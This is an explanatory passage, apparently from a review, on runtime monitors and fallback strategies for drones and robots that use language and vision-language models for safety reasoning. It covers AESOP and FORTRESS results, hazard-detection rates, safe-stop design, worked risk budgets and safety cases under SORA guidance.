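Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment. AESOP reached the language model's chosen landing area every time. A planner that kept recovery paths open but ignored the delay before the model's answer succeeded in 23 per cent of flights, and one that looked for a path only after that answer arrived succeeded in 15 per cent.

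This is good evidence that a planner should allow for the delay. The perfect score is less impressive because the simulation met the conditions of the proof. It assumed that every answer arrived within 1.5 seconds, and it supplied the scene as text, so no camera could fail. A flight also counted as a success if the drone followed the language model's advice to the wrong place.

The choices about when to fall back were less reliable. In a separate test with written descriptions of scenes from an air taxi, GPT-4 reasoning step by step called for a fallback in 89 per cent of dangerous anomalies and 10 per cent of harmless ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the real drone used, called for one in 82 per cent of dangerous anomalies and 28 per cent of harmless ones.

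The real drone's task was to land on a red box. It landed on a blue box instead when another drone was already on the red one, and it hovered in a holding zone when drones occupied both boxes. Every answer arrived within the 4.3-second limit. But the planner's model of flight left out the cushion of air near a surface, which pushed the drone upwards as it approached the blue box. The motion-capture system that tracked the drone's position also had a blind spot there, and the drone jumped before landing. These tests show that the parts can work together, but there were too few tests to estimate how often the parts fail.

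Sinha and colleagues leave to future work the choice of an automatic fallback for when the language model answers late. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a default for a related problem on ships. If the model returns an answer that the software can't read, the ship holds its position. The system acts only after another monitor raises an alert, so it can't respond if that monitor fails to raise one.

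### FORTRESS: finding landing sites in advance

Much of the slow reasoning can happen before anything goes wrong. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which prepares fallbacks during normal flight. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, spends about 5.8 seconds looking for places that match a description such as "empty, horizontal building roofs", and the software stores their coordinates. Another model lists general dangers, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature".

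When a runtime monitor raises an alarm, the drone loads the stored sites. It compares the objects around them with the list of dangers, which takes about a hundredth of a second, then plans a path in 1.28 seconds on average. At 10 metres per second, the drone covers 23 metres while it prepares and brakes, compared with 41 metres for a drone using AESOP with GPT-3.5 Turbo's average delay, if neither slows down first. FORTRESS assumes that the drone has a working monitor, so these figures exclude the time needed to detect the problem.

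A roof that was empty when the drone stored it as a landing site may have people on it a minute later. FORTRESS's detectors are also less accurate at a distance, so it keeps checking for objects and replans as the drone approaches. In a simulated city, it produced safe plans for landing on a roof more than 90 per cent of the time. In the other cases, something unsafe occupied every roof. A planner adapted from AESOP chose paths near a fire engine and a rooftop party, while one that kept 4 metres away from every object often found no path.

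In a demonstration on a real drone, FORTRESS avoided a burning roof, a construction area and a rooftop car park, and landed on a roof garden. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, so the demonstration gives little indication of the failure rate outdoors.

FORTRESS's quick danger check also misses some hazards. Ganai and colleagues tested it on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. With the best of three embedding models, it recognised 82 per cent of unsafe scenes and 98 per cent of safe ones. With the other two, it recognised only 51 and 59 per cent of unsafe scenes. A slower reasoning model, o4-mini, recognised all the unsafe scenes, but took about 2.7 seconds and classed 30 per cent of safe scenes as dangerous. The quick check with its best embedding model had the higher average of the two rates, but a drone designer most concerned about missed dangers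 might prefer the slower model if there is time to use it.

Tests from 2026 still show a trade-off between speed and reliability. *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* compared models on a simulated drone with badly degraded images. The most reliable model took 5.67 seconds to respond on average and 8.36 seconds at most. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel 84 metres during the longest delay. The fastest model averaged 0.70 seconds but did not complete missions reliably.

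A small language model can do better if engineers narrow its task. *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026) reports landing tests in an open field, a city and a forest, with 50 trials for each method in each setting. A planner that avoided obstacles by their shape alone succeeded in 28 to 34 per cent of trials. Adding a small language model lowered success to 6 to 12 per cent, because its invented or badly formatted answers disrupted the planner. When the software gave the model relevant reference text and restricted the form of its answers, success rose to between 74 and 96 per cent, though 13 of the 50 city landings still failed.

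### When hovering, landing or stopping is dangerous

AESOP's proof requires each fallback to be a place where the drone can stay safe indefinitely. An empty field where the drone can land meets this condition. A hovering drone stays safe only while its battery lasts and it can hold its position. In gusty wind, hovering beside a building may be more dangerous than flying away from it.

Landing can be worse than continuing if the drone is above a road, a crowd or water. The DroneResponse team described a failsafe that began to land a drone in a river. Whether stopping is safe also depends on what the robot is doing. A humanoid robot may fall if its motors stop mid-step, and a car that stops safely for its passengers can block an ambulance, as some of Waymo's did.

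*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses simulations to train a monitor that predicts the states from which a given controller can stop the robot safely. If the robot is in any other state, the researchers suggest first moving it back to one from which it can stop. Similarly, a drone might climb away from a wall before hovering.

Some designs try several fallbacks in order. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) starts with a safe stop, then tries backing up to an earlier safe state, replanning, and finally asking a person for help. The stop is guaranteed to be available only if engineers have verified it for every state in which the robot may operate, which is hard to do for a drone in changing wind.

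A timer can also trigger the next fallback. In *Fly0* (2026), a drone flies towards a target whose position comes from a separate vision service. If updates stop, it keeps using the last position for up to four seconds, then hovers. If the service remains unavailable for more than ten seconds, the drone returns home or begins an assisted landing. The rule is easy to test and doesn't leave the drone waiting indefinitely. But at 10 metres per second, the drone could fly 40 metres on old information before hovering.

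### When the fallback needs the failed camera

A fallback that relies on a failing camera can be dangerous even when a runtime monitor correctly detects the failure. For example, ice on the lens might make a drone's vision model miss people. The monitor detects the problem and the drone starts to land, but it uses the same camera to look for an empty roof. If the model misses three people on a roof, that roof appears empty, and the fallback can send the drone towards them.

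AESOP and FORTRESS both depend on object detectors. In a driving simulator, Sinha and colleagues found that AESOP's best text-based monitor was about 94 per cent accurate when the researchers corrected the detector's mistakes, but only 70 per cent when it received the detector's uncorrected descriptions. The detector sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture of one, or missed an anomaly. The simulator's artificial images caused some of these errors, so the gap might be smaller on real roads.

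A monitor can compare the images directly, without using the detector. In the same tests, such a monitor wrongly flagged 5 per cent of normal scenes on familiar routes. On unfamiliar routes, it flagged 57 per cent because it reacted to harmless changes in appearance. The best text-based monitor flagged 19 per cent, though that test again used corrected descriptions.

A model can miss a hazard even when the picture is clear. In one of five trials of the same task in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), a vision-language model missed a wet-floor sign that was visible in its image. The robot's safety software could enforce rules only for hazards that the model identified, so it never applied a rule to avoid the wet floor.

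A better fallback would use information that the failed camera can't corrupt. The drone could use satellite positioning to return to a site it stored while the camera was working, or it could choose an open area from a map. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) mentions combining learning-based methods with public databases as a possible way to improve emergency landing. A map won't show whether people are in the area now, so the drone would still benefit from a separate sensor, such as a thermal camera, for the final descent. A parachute works without a camera but gives the drone little control over where it lands.

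### A budget for the remaining risk

Engineers can estimate the remaining risk by following each failure through the system. In the earlier example of false alarms, which used invented rates, vision fails in 2 per cent of decisions, and the monitor detects 90 per cent of those failures but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other decisions. The table gives the results for 10,000 decisions, assuming that the fallback handles 95 per cent of the failures that the monitor detects.

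| Outcome | Number of decisions |
|---|---|
| Vision fails, and the monitor misses it | 20 |
| Vision fails, the monitor detects it, and the fallback works | 171 |
| Vision fails, the monitor detects it, but the fallback doesn't work | 9 |
| Vision works, but the monitor raises a false alarm | 490 |
| Vision works, and the monitor stays silent | 9,310 |

The system leaves 29 of the 200 failures unhandled, which is 0.29 per cent of decisions. Without the monitor and fallback, all 200 would go unhandled. About 73 per cent of the system's alerts are false (490 of 670).

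A false alarm can itself cause harm when no person checks it. If one needless landing in 50 damages something or injures someone, the 490 false alarms cause about ten harmful landings, which the figure of 0.29 per cent doesn't include. A drone that lands every few minutes may also complete few deliveries, even if it rarely hits anything. *RESCUE* (2026), which concerns robot arms, argues for evaluating a monitor together with the intervention that its alarms trigger, not just by how well it predicts failure. For the same reason, *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* calls for developers to report how often a robot uses each fallback alongside its collision rate.

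Multiplying the rates is correct if each rate comes from the situations it applies to. The 95 per cent, for example, must be how often the fallback works after the monitor has detected a vision failure. Engineers often have only separate tests of the vision model, the monitor and the fallback. If they multiply those results, they assume that a problem in one part doesn't make a problem in another more likely.

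Snow can break that assumption. Suppose a drone makes a tenth of its decisions in snow, where vision fails 11 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent in clear weather. The average failure rate is still 2 per cent. In clear weather, the monitor still detects 90 per cent of failures and the fallback handles 95 per cent of those, but in snow the figures drop to 60 and 70 per cent. In 10,000 decisions, about 13 failures in clear weather and 64 in snow then go unhandled. The overall rate of unhandled failures is 0.77 per cent, more than two and a half times the original estimate. In snow alone, it is 6.4 per cent.

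Rajaprakash and colleagues describe the same danger in robot arms, where a change of scene can disrupt the arm's model and make its failure detector's threshold unreliable. A second monitor that uses the same camera and training data may therefore add much less protection than expected from testing it separately.

The budget also needs a unit of time. If a flight includes 100 independent decisions, an unhandled failure rate of 0.29 per cent per decision gives about a 25 per cent chance of at least one unhandled failure per flight. Real failures tend to cluster because ice on the lens, for example, stays there from one frame to the next. Clustering leaves the average number of failures unchanged but concentrates them in fewer flights, where repeated checks by the same monitor may all miss the problem.

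### What a safety case has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. To make one for a drone like AESOP's, engineers would have to define the permitted weather, speeds and places, and give the rates of missed failures and false alarms in each of those conditions. They would also have to show that the drone can reach a fallback from every state in which an alarm might sound, even with the longest delay they expect, and identify every sensor, computer and network that the vision model, monitor and fallback share.

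AESOP's proof could support the claim about reaching a fallback, but its assumptions also need evidence. The planner's 4.3-second limit covered only 95 per cent of trial queries. If delays in operation matched those in the trials, late answers alone could use up the 5 per cent that the example budget allows for unsuccessful fallbacks. The upward push near the blue box also shows that the planner did not predict the drone's motion perfectly.

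Testing alone can rarely establish a very low failure rate. If engineers see no unhandled failures in independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about three divided by the number of trials. AESOP's 500 successful simulations therefore support only the claim that it fails to reach the chosen area less than about 0.6 per cent of the time under the simulated conditions. To show that unhandled failures occur less than once per million flights, engineers would need about three million flights without one. A safety case for such a low rate would have to combine flight data with proofs, tests of individual parts and evidence that the parts' failures don't share a cause.

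The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), guidance from an international group of aviation authorities, considers the risk of a drone's whole operation. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* explains that SORA sets very high integrity levels for drones over cities, mainly because a falling drone could hit someone on the ground. Integrity means how much a safety measure reduces the risk, and assurance means how well the evidence supports that claim. A runtime monitor would need both, so a good average test score would not be enough.

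SORA's default way to reduce the force of a crash is a parachute. The 2021 paper on certifying emergency landings found that the guidance lacked an acceptable measure for many flights over densely populated areas. The paper proposed requirements for a drone that uses its camera to choose a landing zone and a runtime monitor to check the choice. The requirements were written to fit SORA, but no aviation authority had adopted them.

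Their monitor rejected some large areas of road that the vision model failed to recognise, but it missed many other regions that contained roads. The researchers still needed a formal quantitative study to show that the system met their assurance requirements. The 2022 evaluation used landing-zone selection with three kinds of runtime monitor and reported a significant improvement over the parachute. That comparison is useful evidence for a safety case because it measures the whole landing system, including the monitor's effect on where the drone lands.
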